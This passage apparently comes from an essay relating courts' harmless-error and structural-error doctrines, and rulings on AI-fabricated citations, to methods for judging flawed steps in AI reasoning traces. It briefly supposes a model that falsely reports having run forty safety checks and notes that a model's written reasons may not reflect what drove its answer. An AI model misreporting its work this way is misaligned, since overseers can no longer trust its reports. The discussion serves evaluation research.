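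One of the errors was using the wrong test for causation. The WBK Firm's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling Affirming FDIC Sanctions Against Former CEO* explains that this may have led the FDIC to blame Calcutt for harms it would not otherwise have attributed to him. That could have affected whether the FDIC punished him and how severely. A court need not send a case back if the outcome is all but certain, but the outcome in this case was not.

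English judges have to make the kind of prediction that American courts usually leave to the agency. When someone challenges a public body's decision, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, added in 2015, requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for that person would not have been "substantially different" without the conduct complained of. The court may make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before 2015, judges generally withheld a remedy on this ground only if the decision would inevitably have been the same.

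Before rerunning a model with the flawed step corrected, the assessor needs to decide what counts as a "substantially" different outcome. For example, if the original answer was a refusal, would an offer of a much smaller loan count?

### One refusal under seven tests

Suppose a lender uses a model to assess loan applications. Its policy allows but does not require refusal when debt payments take more than 40 percent of an applicant's income. The model writes that an applicant missed two payments last year and that her debt payments take 45 percent of her income, then refuses the loan. The 45 percent figure is correct, but she made all her payments on time.

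An assessor corrects the line about missed payments and has the model finish the trace 100 times. The model refuses 65 times and approves 35, compared with 97 refusals and 3 approvals when the false line is left in. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the table treats them as exact.

| Test | Question about the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tendency to influence (*Kungys*) | Could a false line like this sway a decision of this kind? | Material |
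| Any reasonable likelihood (*Napue*) | Can the lender rule out, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the line contributed? | Material |
| Reasonable probability (*Strickland*) | Is the chance of approval after correction high enough to undermine confidence in the refusal? | Probably material |
| More likely than not | Would the corrected trace probably have ended in approval? | Refusal stands |
| Deletion (*Franks*) | Do the remaining lines justify refusal? | Refusal stands |
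| Stated grounds (*Chenery*) | Do the model's own sound reasons support the refusal, and would it certainly have refused on those alone? | Decide again |
| Section 31(2A) | Is it highly likely that the model would have refused anyway? | Remedy available |

The results depend heavily on the lender's policy. If the policy required refusal above 40 percent, and the model followed it in all 100 corrected runs, the false line would still be material under *Kungys*, but the refusal would stand under every other test.

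The three approvals with the false line in place also matter, because if the model had approved 35 times out of 100 with or without that line, the line would not have changed the chance of refusal, and the applicant would have been unlucky. The Court excluded this kind of luck in *Strickland* by telling judges to ignore the possibility of an arbitrary or lawless decision.

The Court also told judges to imagine a reasonable and impartial decision-maker and to disregard the habits of the actual one. It called the trial judge's testimony at a later hearing in Washington's case irrelevant to whether the lawyer's errors had mattered. An assessor who wants to know how a false line affected a model should instead study that model's habits closely.

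The legal approach is still useful when a model is biased. Suppose the model refuses everyone from the applicant's neighbourhood, so that all 100 corrected runs end in refusal. The false line then made no difference to the model's decision, but an impartial lender might well have approved the loan. The majority in *Glossip* rejected a similar defence when it refused to assume that jurors would have believed Sneed no matter what they learned about him.

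### What deletion misses

Striking out the false part tests only whether the remaining reasons justify the outcome. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show what the decision-maker relied on. In the loan example, the 45 percent figure is enough to justify refusal under the lender's policy, but it doesn't ensure refusal, since the model approved the loan in 35 of the 100 runs that included it.

The Court drew the same distinction in *Kyles*. Kyles did not have to show that the remaining evidence would have been insufficient to convict him, because a jury can acquit even when the evidence would support a conviction. The dissenting justices pointed to two eyewitnesses whose testimony the withheld material did not undermine. The majority accepted that a jury might have convicted on such testimony, but it still ordered a new trial.

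This weakness does less harm in a case like *Franks*, because probable cause is a threshold. The reviewing judge decides whether the affidavit meets it and doesn't need to know which sentence persuaded the judge who issued the warrant. Deletion works well for an AI decision that follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting any application that arrives after the deadline, but badly when the model weighs several considerations, as in most decisions about credit, hiring or sentencing.

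Striking out the missed payments also leaves out the applicant's actual payment history, a perfect record that counted in her favour. And the false line may have affected how the model treated the true line about her debt. If the model had written that a 45 percent debt burden was especially worrying in someone who misses payments, deleting the missed payments would leave the figure but remove the reason for the extra worry. The Court made a similar point in *Strickland*, where it told judges to separate the findings an error had affected from those it had not, and to reconsider the affected ones.

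The *Chenery* rule stops the lender from defending the refusal with a reason the model never gave, but it treats the stated reasons as the real ones. An agency is responsible for the reasons it publishes, so a court can hold it to them without asking what its officials privately thought. A model's written reasons, however, may have had little to do with its answer, as the reversed questions about the Ajay River suggested. The lender might strike out the missed payments and point to the debt figure, which the model did write down, even though neither line affected the refusal. Researchers who delete a line and then let the model continue can at least see whether its answer changes.

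## Errors that are never treated as harmless

American appeal courts normally order a new trial for a few constitutional errors, called structural errors, without considering whether the error affected the verdict. The courts' reasons for treating these errors separately can help people assessing AI reasoning recognize flaws they can't judge by rerunning the model.

### A coerced confession and a biased judge

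The modern division comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison in New York when another inmate, Anthony Sarivola, heard a rumour that he had killed a child. Sarivola, a paid FBI informant posing as a gangster, said he knew other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly and offered to protect him if he told the truth. Fulminante then confessed to murdering his eleven-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona. After his release he confessed again, to Sarivola's fiancée. An Arizona jury heard both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

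The Supreme Court decided three issues, each by a different majority of five justices. One majority held that Sarivola had coerced the first confession. Another held that using a coerced confession can be harmless. A third held that it had not been harmless here, so Fulminante got a new trial.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the second of those majorities, distinguished trial errors from structural defects. A trial error happens while the lawyers are presenting the case to the jury, and a court can weigh it against the other evidence. A structural defect, such as a biased judge or a defendant without a lawyer, affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds", so the court has no unaffected part of the trial to weigh it against.

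Classing a coerced confession as a trial error was odd. In *Chapman*, the Court had given three examples of errors that earlier cases never treated as harmless: a coerced confession, a biased judge and the lack of a lawyer. Rehnquist read that passage as a description of past decisions, not a rule. He accepted that a confession can be devastating, but said that a court would then find the error harmful.

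Justice White and three others disagreed. They thought nobody could know how much weight jurors had given to a confession, which is probably the most damaging kind of evidence. They added that the ban on coerced confessions covers true confessions as well as false ones, because its main purpose is to stop the government from forcing people to convict themselves. They also did not think Rehnquist's division explained the earlier cases. Under those cases, a judge's failure to tell jurors about the presumption of innocence could be harmless but a failure to explain reasonable doubt could not, even though both instructions come at the same stage of a trial.

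Rehnquist was right that courts can assess a confession's effect, since the third majority did so. It noted that the prosecutor had told jurors that the other evidence fell "a little short" of proving who fired the gun. It also thought jurors might not have believed Donna's story on its own. She claimed that Fulminante had described the murder in answer to a casual question when they had just met, and that she had then told no one in authority. But White's argument about the purpose of the ban doesn't depend on whether courts can measure a confession's effect, and Rehnquist's test doesn't address it. Under *Fulminante*, a court can uphold a conviction even though the jury heard a confession that government agents coerced, if the prosecution proves that the confession made no difference to the verdict.

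### Three reasons for not asking about the effect

In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), Justice Kennedy gave three reasons why the U.S. Supreme Court treats some errors as structural. First, the right may protect something other than a correct verdict. Defendants who represent themselves usually make a conviction more likely, but the law lets them make that choice. Second, the error's effect may be too hard to measure. If a judge wrongly refuses to let a defendant use the lawyer he has chosen, nobody can say how that lawyer would have run the case. The prosecution could almost never prove the error harmless, so Kennedy thought letting prosecutors try would waste effort. Third, some errors always make a trial unfair, such as giving no lawyer to a defendant who can't afford one.

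More than one reason can apply to the same error. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez*, the majority called the effects of losing a chosen lawyer "unquantifiable and indeterminate". It also said the Constitution specifically guarantees this choice, so a judge who denies it has violated the defendant's rights even if the trial was otherwise fair.

The errors in the table come from the UNC School of Government's *Structural Errors*, a guide for lawyers in North Carolina. Most of the reasons come from Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Weaver*, which doesn't cover *McCoy* because that case was decided a year later.

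| Structural error | Leading case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No lawyer for a defendant who can't afford one | *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) | Always unfair |
| Faulty definition of reasonable doubt | *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) | Always unfair |
| Judge with a financial interest in the result | *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) | Unfair to the defendant or damaging to the system |
| Racial discrimination in choosing the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges | *Vasquez v. Hillery* (1986) | Unfair to the defendant or damaging to the system |
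| Denial of the defendant's chosen lawyer | *Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006) | Too hard to measure |
| Closing the courtroom without good cause | *Waller v. Georgia* (1984) | Too hard to measure; also protects the press and public |
| Refusing to let defendants represent themselves | *McKaskle v. Wiggins* (1984) | Protects the defendant's choice |
| Lawyer admits guilt against the client's wishes | *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) | Protects the defendant's choice |

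Even a structural error doesn't always lead to a new trial. At Kentel Weaver's murder trial in Boston, potential jurors filled the courtroom, so a court officer kept out the public, including Weaver's mother and her minister, during two days of jury selection. His lawyer thought this was lawful and didn't object. Five years later, Weaver argued that the lawyer had failed him. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that closing a courtroom is a structural error, but because nobody had objected at the time, it required Weaver to show a reasonable probability that the verdict would have been different. The Court assumed that showing the trial was fundamentally unfair would also be enough. Weaver didn't get a new trial because he could show neither.

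Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked how a defendant could ever prove an effect that the Court itself considered too hard to measure. The majority had no good answer. Its better argument was that if the lawyer had objected at once, the judge could have opened the courtroom or explained why it had to stay closed.

The remedy can also be smaller than a new trial. In *Waller*, a judge closed a week-long hearing on whether to exclude some evidence to the public. The Supreme Court ordered a new public hearing, with no retrial if the same evidence was found admissible. Similarly, someone who finds such a defect in a long reasoning trace can keep the work before it and repeat only what came after.

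### When a test is possible but unreliable

Courts disagree about what makes an effect too hard to measure. *A Comprehensive Consideration of the Structural Error Doctrine* (Henderson, 2020) surveyed about 900 opinions and concluded that the criteria for structural error had become less clear since the idea was introduced.

A recent murder-for-hire case shows the difficulty. After a jury convicted Erik Maund, Bryon Brockway and Adam Carey, the trial judge discovered that the court had mistakenly given the jurors ten exhibits that were not in evidence. In one of them, a recording, Brockway said that Carey hadn't known about the plot. Carey had wanted to use the recording at trial, but the judge ruled that if he did, his co-defendants could introduce testimony that Carey had later said nobody cared about the victims, so Carey left the recording out. The jurors probably heard it anyway, but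 they never heard the testimony.

The trial judge ordered new trials because the error's effect was too hard to measure. Measuring it would require considering the missing testimony too, and guessing what the lawyers would have said about both. The appeal court reversed him. Judge Ritz (2026), in *United States v. Maund*, reasoned that courts regularly measure the effect of similar errors, and found this one harmless. Carey's lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Perry and Bailey, in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the appeal court treated its ability to carry out a harmless-error test as proof that the test was reliable.

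Perry and Bailey draw a sound distinction, although they are advocates and the strong evidence against their client may well justify the result. The distinction matters even more with AI, because rerunning a model always produces a number. Suppose a false instruction appears at the top of a prompt, and an assessor restarts the model from halfway down the trace 100 times. If the model gives the same answer 97 times, that figure does not measure the effect of the instruction, which was present in every run.

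### Aidid's proposal for AI errors

Aidid (2026), in *Harmless AI Error*, argues that AI systems process information so differently from people that the errors they introduce into criminal cases can be hard to anticipate or even detect, and may not fit traditional ideas of harmlessness. The technology may also hide violations of constitutional rights. He therefore proposes an "AI error threshold" based on arbitrariness. Courts would apply ordinary harmless-error review to errors below the threshold and stricter scrutiny, close to the treatment of structural errors, to those above it.

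Arbitrariness describes how an error arose, but the existing rules depend on what the error did or which right it violated. Suppose speech-recognition software transcribes a police interview and, for no discernible reason, changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday". Nobody could have predicted the mistake, but a court can correct the word and consider whether the day mattered, just as it would for a typist's slip. Suppose instead that a risk-scoring system consistently rates people from one neighbourhood as more dangerous than they are. Its errors are predictable, but they are much more like those of a biased judge. If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, Aidid's line misclassifies both errors. If it means lacking a good reason, both errors are arbitrary, and the line doesn't separate them.

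Aidid is right to worry about errors that nobody can detect, but disclosure would help more than automatic reversal, which doesn't help a defendant who never learns that there was an error. If a supplier refuses to let anyone rerun its system, or has deleted the version that made the decision, the error's effect may be impossible to measure. Kennedy's second reason already covers that situation, whether or not the error was arbitrary.

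### Which flaws in AI reasoning are similar?

Kennedy was writing about trials, so his reasons apply to AI by analogy, not as law. An error's effect is usually easier to measure in AI than in a trial. Measurement becomes impossible mainly when the model or the full prompt is gone, or when the model was dealing with people or events that nobody can bring back. His reason based on rights other than the right to a correct result applies fully to AI.

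A misread question can affect every later step. Suppose someone asks how many of 100 patients failed to improve, and the model counts those who did. It finds 50, which is also the right answer to the original question. Correcting one line in the middle won't help, because the later lines still follow from the misreading. The assessor has to restate the question correctly and start again. If the new answer is also 50, the misreading didn't change the number, but the original reasoning still doesn't support it.

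A partial misreading can be harmless. In *Neder*, the judge had not let the jury decide one element of the offence. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this to describing an element wrongly, which courts already treated as an error that could be harmless. A model that checks only four of the five conditions for a grant has made a similar mistake, and an assessor can check whether the applicant meets the fifth. If the model assessed her for the wrong grant altogether, it never decided her application, much as Sullivan's jury never validly found him guilty. There is then no proper decision to test counterfactually, and a new run would produce the first one.

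An undisclosed hint can influence the whole trace without appearing in any line of it. For example, a model might be marking an essay with a prompt that includes a note saying the teacher expects the student to fail. The model never mentions the note but judges every paragraph harshly. No single line is flawed, so testing individual steps may not reveal the note's influence. The assessor can more easily test the note as a whole by removing it and having the model mark the essay again several times.

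A bias that the model acquired in training is harder to test, because there may be no otherwise identical model without the bias to compare it with. The assessor can change an applicant's name or address and see whether the result changes, but this tests only for biases the assessor thinks to look for. Some complaints also don't depend on the result of such a test. In *Vasquez*, the Supreme Court set aside a conviction because of racial discrimination in choosing the grand jury, although a properly chosen trial jury had found the defendant guilty on overwhelming evidence. If a model's trace cites an applicant's race as a reason to refuse her, her complaint stands even if there is evidence that the model would have refused her anyway.

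Fabricated evidence usually belongs with the trial errors, not with the errors that call for automatic rejection. If a model invents a medical study and relies on it, an assessor can remove the study and see whether the recommendation changes. Inventing a study is serious, but that doesn't make its effect harder to measure, just as coercion didn't make Fulminante's confession a structural error. Removing all of its influence can still be difficult. The invented study may have made a weak but genuine one seem more convincing, as Fulminante's first confession did for the second, or kept the model from searching for real evidence.

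The test also can't show whether the fabricated claim is true. Suppose a model reports that it ran forty safety checks on a program and all passed, when it ran none. It may recommend releasing the program even after an assessor deletes the report. The false report then made no difference to the recommendation, but someone still has to run the checks to find out whether the program is safe.

A counterfactual test can be beside the point, most clearly when the person affected is owed reasons for the decision. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions requires American agencies to engage in reasoned decision-making. Suppose an agency uses a model to stop a woman's disability benefit, and the only reason it gives her is that she missed a medical examination that she actually attended. The agency reruns the model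 without the false line and gets the same result 100 times out of 100. It has shown that the mistake didn't change the outcome, but it still hasn't given her a valid reason for losing the benefit, and she can't contest a reason she has never seen. The agency should either give her the real grounds and let her answer them, or decide again.

Some slips in a statement of reasons are still harmless. If the letter gives the wrong date for an examination that she did miss, she still knows why she lost the benefit and can challenge the decision. An assessor can also use reruns to test a new explanation. If the agency now says the real reason was her income, the assessor can change the income figure and see whether the model still stops the benefit. If it does every time, income probably wasn't the real reason either.

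## Court rulings on decisions that contained AI errors

Several courts have had to decide what to do with a ruling whose author had relied on an AI tool and included its output in the decision. In better-known cases, a lawyer cites an invented precedent and somebody notices before the judge rules. In an English claim for £89.4 million, for instance, a judge received 45 citations, and a court assistant found that 18 of the cases didn't exist. The judge knew this when she ruled, so the false citations had no more effect on her decision than a mistake that a model catches and corrects.

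### Upholding an order because the law was right

In Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, two defendants in a property dispute asked a trial judge to strike out a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer whom the court had sent to inspect the land. They said he had colluded with the plaintiffs and ignored an instruction to take a local surveyor. In August 2025 the judge refused, reasoning that the report was one piece of evidence among others, that the defendants could challenge it at trial, and that an unsupported allegation of collusion was not enough to remove it. She cited four earlier judgments in support, none of which existed.

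The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, whose 2026 judgment the database Indian Kanoon lists under the wrong title, *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*. The High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the judgments it displayed were genuine, and put them in her order. She tried to trace them only after the High Court asked, and failed. Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, says a litigant had cited the judgments, but the judge's account contradicts this.

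The High Court upheld the judge's order. It held that invented citations invalidate an order only if they lead the judge to state or apply the law incorrectly. It compared her reasoning with two genuine Supreme Court decisions on commissioners' reports and found that they supported it. It added that the order did the defendants no harm at that stage, since they could still cross-examine the commissioner.

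This resembles the guilt-based review of convictions, except that the court checks whether the ruling was legally correct instead of whether the defendant was guilty. It is easier to defend here because a higher court can determine the law at least as well as a trial judge can, but when it reviews a conviction, it hasn't seen the witnesses the jury saw. American appeal courts also often uphold a lower court's ruling for a reason the lower court didn't give, since the *Chenery* rule covers only agencies.

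But the correct law left the judge some choice. The procedural rule that the High Court quoted lets a court order a further inquiry if it is dissatisfied "for any reason" with the commissioner's work. It might have been lawful either to keep the report for trial, as she did, or to order a new inspection with a surveyor. Four judgments apparently supporting the first option could have discouraged her from considering the second. The High Court was already corresponding with her and could have asked about this. In her reply, as the High Court summarized it, she explained how the citations got into the order but not whether she would have ruled the same way without them.

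### Setting a decision aside whatever the effect

The defendants appealed again, to the Supreme Court of India. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, an interim order of 27 February 2026, two judges said the case concerned them because of the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They also told the trial court not to proceed on the commissioner's report for the time being, which was much of what the defendants had wanted.

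A finding of misconduct concerns the judge, however, and a careless judge can still make the right order. The February ruling didn't say what should finally happen to the order in this case. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) quotes the defendants' lawyer as saying, "Now we have to see how far they are willing to take it." At a hearing on 5 May, according to Shrivastava, the judges asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up an expert committee. The judges made no formal order and listed the case again for 26 May.

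The same two judges laid down a general rule on 2 July in another case, the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), which concerned a loan guaranteed by a company called Essel Infraprojects. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked an insolvency tribunal to open proceedings against Essel. Essel argued that a corporate reorganization had moved its liabilities to another company. The tribunal rejected this argument in August 2024, citing six Supreme Court decisions. Three of the decisions did not exist, and two were real but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The sixth citation combined a real case's reference number with the wrong name and an invented paragraph. An appeal tribunal repeated the list and upheld the order.

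The Supreme Court of India held that a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if fake material entered the decision-making, whether or not the material had a direct or indirect bearing on the ruling. A court must set the ruling aside even if only "an iota" of such material was involved. The judges cancelled both tribunals' orders and sent the bank's application back for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks, without expressing a view on who should win.

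The bank might have kept its order under the High Court's test. The appeal tribunal had also relied on a real clause of the guarantee, under which Essel's liability would survive its absorption by or amalgamation with another company. This clause was central to Essel's defence, but it did not settle the dispute. As the Supreme Court quotes it, the clause does not mention a demerger, which was part of the reorganization, and Essel's side also relied on a later letter that left the guarantee out. A court could still have tested the order against the contract and genuine law, but the Supreme Court chose not to.

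Its reasons had more to do with protecting the courts than with this dispute. It compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because both are "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices". The comparison is exaggerated, but two tribunals had failed to notice the fake precedents. The judges also pointed out that courts trust lawyers' citations and that verifying every one would be a serious hardship. In the terms of *Weaver*, they were protecting something other than a correct result.

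The bank had to start again almost two years after the first order, though it had done nothing wrong. It swore that its lawyers had not cited the six authorities, and the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Wire's *Fake AI Cases Entered an NCLT Insolvency Order* notes that the judgment doesn't establish who generated them, with what tool, or whether either tribunal member knew. Essel's side won a new hearing without showing that the fake cases had hurt it.

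In September a different pair of Supreme Court judges extended the rule to officials. A customs officer in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to get a lower tariff. According to RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Customs Penalty for AI-Hallucinated Citations*, the judges themselves checked the authorities cited in the officer's order. Some cases didn't exist, some had false references, and some were real but did not contain the propositions he attributed to them. The government's lawyer did not object, and the Court cancelled the penalty without considering whether Gadiya had misdescribed the diamonds. This result is easier to accept than the one in July, because the decision belonged to a customs officer and *Chenery* would have led to the same result.

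An American court reached a similar result without announcing so broad a rule. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Nimat Shahid had asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her of the case only by publishing a notice. The court refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and required a new hearing, without deciding whether the notice had been adequate. It also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 because her appeal brief contained eleven more bogus citations. The court said the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI.

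The husband's lawyer also appeared to have written the trial court's order. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so the trial judge may have decided for his own reasons and never thought about the two cases, or he may have read them in the draft and found them persuasive. The signed order doesn't show which happened. A new hearing avoids having to guess, and it is much less of a burden in a dispute over notice than in a murder trial.

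### Whether the judge did the reasoning

Judges can also be criticized for letting a chatbot decide a case, even when they cite nothing false. In 2023 a Colombian judge ruled on medical treatment for an autistic child and included a conversation with ChatGPT in his judgment. Pandit and Zaffar report that he said the tool assisted his reasoning and did not replace it. One of the questions he asked ChatGPT was whether an autistic child is exempt from paying fees for therapy, which was close to the point he had to decide.

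Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It concluded that ChatGPT had not taken the judge's place, because he had reached a reasoned decision before he consulted it. The Court therefore found no breach of the right to due process. It also told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidance on AI.

The Court in effect found that the judge's decision did not depend on ChatGPT's answers, and it inferred this from the order of events. The inference is sound if the judge had finished deciding before consulting ChatGPT, but weaker if he had only a provisional view. ChatGPT agreed with him, and a judge who gets agreement may stop looking for objections he would otherwise have found. It would be more revealing to know what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered no, but the order of events doesn't show that.

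In October 2025, the criminal appeal court in Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, annulled a man's robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. The evidence of AI use was a single line left in the trial judge's written judgment, which reads in English roughly "here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The court objected that the trial judge appeared to have delegated part of his reasoning to a machine, and that nobody could trace how he had reached his conclusion.

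An opponent of the annulment can argue that an irregularity should void a judgment only if it caused someone concrete harm, a familiar principle in civil-law countries such as Argentina. The leftover line doesn't show any harm. It isn't a false statement about the robbery, and the word "re-edited" suggests that point IV had an earlier version, which the judge may have written himself. If he did, the chatbot might only have tidied his prose. But it might equally have written both versions. The convicted man can't prove which happened because he doesn't have the conversation, and it seems unfair for him to lose because he lacks a record that only the judge could have kept.

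### Right result or trustworthy process

| Decision under review | Question the reviewing court asked | Evidence about the AI's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayawada property order | Was the law correct and correctly applied? | The judge's own explanation | Upheld; appeal to the Supreme Court followed |
| Indian insolvency order | Did fake precedents enter the decision? | Text of the order; the bank's affidavit | Tribunal must decide again |
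| Surat customs penalty | Did fake precedents enter the decision? | Text of the order | Another officer must decide |
| Georgia divorce order | Did the order rely on cases that don't exist? | Text of the order; the lawyer's later brief | New hearing |
| Colombian health ruling | Did ChatGPT replace the judge's reasoning? | When the judge consulted it | No breach found |
| Esquel robbery conviction | Can the reasoning be traced to the judge? | One leftover sentence | New trial, different judge |

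Only the Colombian court ruled on whether the AI's output had influenced the judge's decision. The Andhra Pradesh High Court came close when it said that an order would be set aside if fake rulings had led to a legal mistake, but it checked only whether there was a mistake. The other courts considered it enough that the AI material was present, or that it created doubt about who had done the reasoning.

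An invented citation is evidence about the rest of the decision, which is a good argument for looking at the process. A judge who cites a case dated 1071 has not checked that citation, and may not have checked the others or the facts. The majority in *Glossip* reasoned similarly about Sneed's lie. On this view, the fake case matters even if it changed nothing, because it gives the losing side a reason to distrust parts of the decision that look sound. That is a reason to check those parts, which a reviewing court can often do. If they all turn out to be right, the fake case doesn't show that the whole decision is worthless.

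The "iota" rule also singles out the wrong cases. Suppose a judge cites three genuine judgments and one invented one for a point that nobody disputes. The rule makes her order void. If another judge lets a chatbot decide the case, then checks that every citation is real and deletes any leftover chatbot phrases, the rule doesn't affect his order, though he did far less of the thinking. The Supreme Court of India limited its ruling to fake material that someone presents or relies on as precedent, and elsewhere in the judgment it insisted on human control at every stage. But an invented citation is only a rough sign that this control has failed. Courts probably focus on invented citations because they are easy to detect.

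A better rule would use the burden of proof from *Chapman*. A court would set the decision aside unless the side defending it could show that the fake material made no difference, for example because genuine law left the judge only one possible answer. A court would probably set aside the Vijayawada order, since the judge had a choice about how to deal with the report. A ruling that a claim was filed two years late would stand despite an invented citation if the deadline was clear and nobody disputed the dates. This rule would deter carelessness less than automatic reversal does, but disciplining the person who failed to check can provide some of that deterrence without penalizing a bank that cited nothing false.

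Either approach would work better with records. The Wire argues for preserving the insolvency tribunal's drafts, research histories and digital records so that an inquiry can find out who generated the six authorities and who failed to check them. The same records would help show whether the errors affected the decision. A draft that reached the same conclusion before anyone consulted the tool would be good evidence that the conclusion didn't come from the tool, and much better evidence than a judge's recollection months later.

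Someone new had to decide the customs and Esquel cases, while the insolvency application went back to the same tribunal. A new decision-maker is safer, because a person who has already ruled may remember the conclusion and look for fresh support for it. A model can do something similar only if its earlier text is still in its context. If an assessor deletes an invented case from a trace but leaves the paragraphs that the model built on it, those paragraphs can still influence the new answer, much as a judge's earlier ruling can influence a rehearing.

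## Finding the flawed step and tracing what rests on it

A flawed step in a reasoning trace is usually harder to find than a bad citation, because the trace may run to hundreds of lines, many of which state nothing that can be looked up. The assessor has to divide the trace into steps, check each one, and work out which later steps depend on the ones that fail.

### Dividing and labelling the trace

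Line breaks don't reliably show where a step ends, because some models break after every short remark and others run several inferences together. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models find errors in mathematics, used a language model to re-divide each solution into logically complete paragraphs. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step. A model then sorts the sentences by role, such as planning or computing, and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach".

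The assessor also needs a rule for what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for the first false step in models' solutions to very hard physics questions. Under their rules, a model makes an error if it applies conservation of energy incorrectly, even if it later drops the approach, but not if it applies it correctly, finds that it doesn't help and tries something else.

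Experts often disagree about where an error is. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions they were checking, mostly because no three annotators out of five agreed. If two neighbouring steps both look like the source of the error, it makes sense to test both.

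Both teams recorded only the first error because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a false one. The first error may not be the one that most affects the answer, and Yeadon and colleagues chose not to judge which error does.

### Step graders and model judges

A process reward model, or step grader, is a model trained to score each step of a trace. Some graders learn from human labels. In one widely used set, PRM800K, people marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as +1 (correct and reasonable), −1 (incorrect or unreasonable) or 0 (ambiguous).

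Human labels are expensive, so other graders learn from final answers. One method, Math-Shepherd, restarts a model after each step and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, showed that this can mark correct steps as wrong. They asked a small model to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It usually got the first two right and failed at the addition. Whether it failed depended mostly on the numbers in the question, so on questions where it failed, continuations from the correct early steps nearly always failed too, and the method often marked those steps as wrong.

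The change in this score from one step to the next is the push that Du and colleagues measured. It is useful to know but a poor way to find flaws, because it misses false steps that leave the model's chances unchanged. Human labels still help. In tests reported in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the grader with large-scale step-by-step supervision located errors best, and one that learned from automatically inferred labels did very poorly.

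An assessor can also ask a general-purpose model to read the trace. Yeadon and colleagues tried eight of them on 237 traces. The most accurate, Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed traces and passed 96% of the clean ones. On average, the eight models correctly identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed traces.

Telling these judges the correct answer raised their detection rate by about 30 percentage points on flawed traces that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no sign of improvement on flawed traces that ended in a right one. The researchers then told seven of the judges that a trace's own wrong answer was correct. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had previously located the error exactly, it now marked the trace as error-free.

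*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on how often the judges accepted it, while changing only the final number cut acceptance by 75 and 64 points for two of the three judges. It is better not to show the judge the answer, because errors that might be harmless often occur in traces with right answers, where a judge that has the answer is least useful.

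### Two slips in one fraction

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three types of error with a school algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator.

| Step | Correct chain | Flawed chain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | Let the numerator be x | None |
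| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | None |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | Ungrounded |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | Invalid |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = 5 | Propagated |

An ungrounded step conflicts with the information given, as when the model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5. An invalid step doesn't follow from the steps before it. For example, the model might multiply 3 by 7 incorrectly and write 5x = 9x − 20 instead of 5x = 9x − 21. A propagated error follows correctly from an earlier false step, as when the model then solves 5x = 9x − 20 and gets x = 5.

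If the assessor corrects only the 20, the equation becomes 4x = 21 and the answer is 5.25, which is still wrong. If she corrects 3/5 to 2/5 and reworks the rest, she gets 14. Both slips changed the number, but only the 3/5 determined whether the answer was right, and someone who checked only the algebra would have missed it.

### How ARES checks a chain

A model that reads the whole flawed chain may accept x = 5 because it follows from the line above. You and colleagues designed a method called ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) to prevent this. It checks each step using only the given facts and the earlier steps that have passed. The checking is done by an entailment model, usually a language model that estimates how probable it is that one set of statements implies another. The procedure is as follows:

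1. Start with the facts in the question, which ARES normally takes as true.
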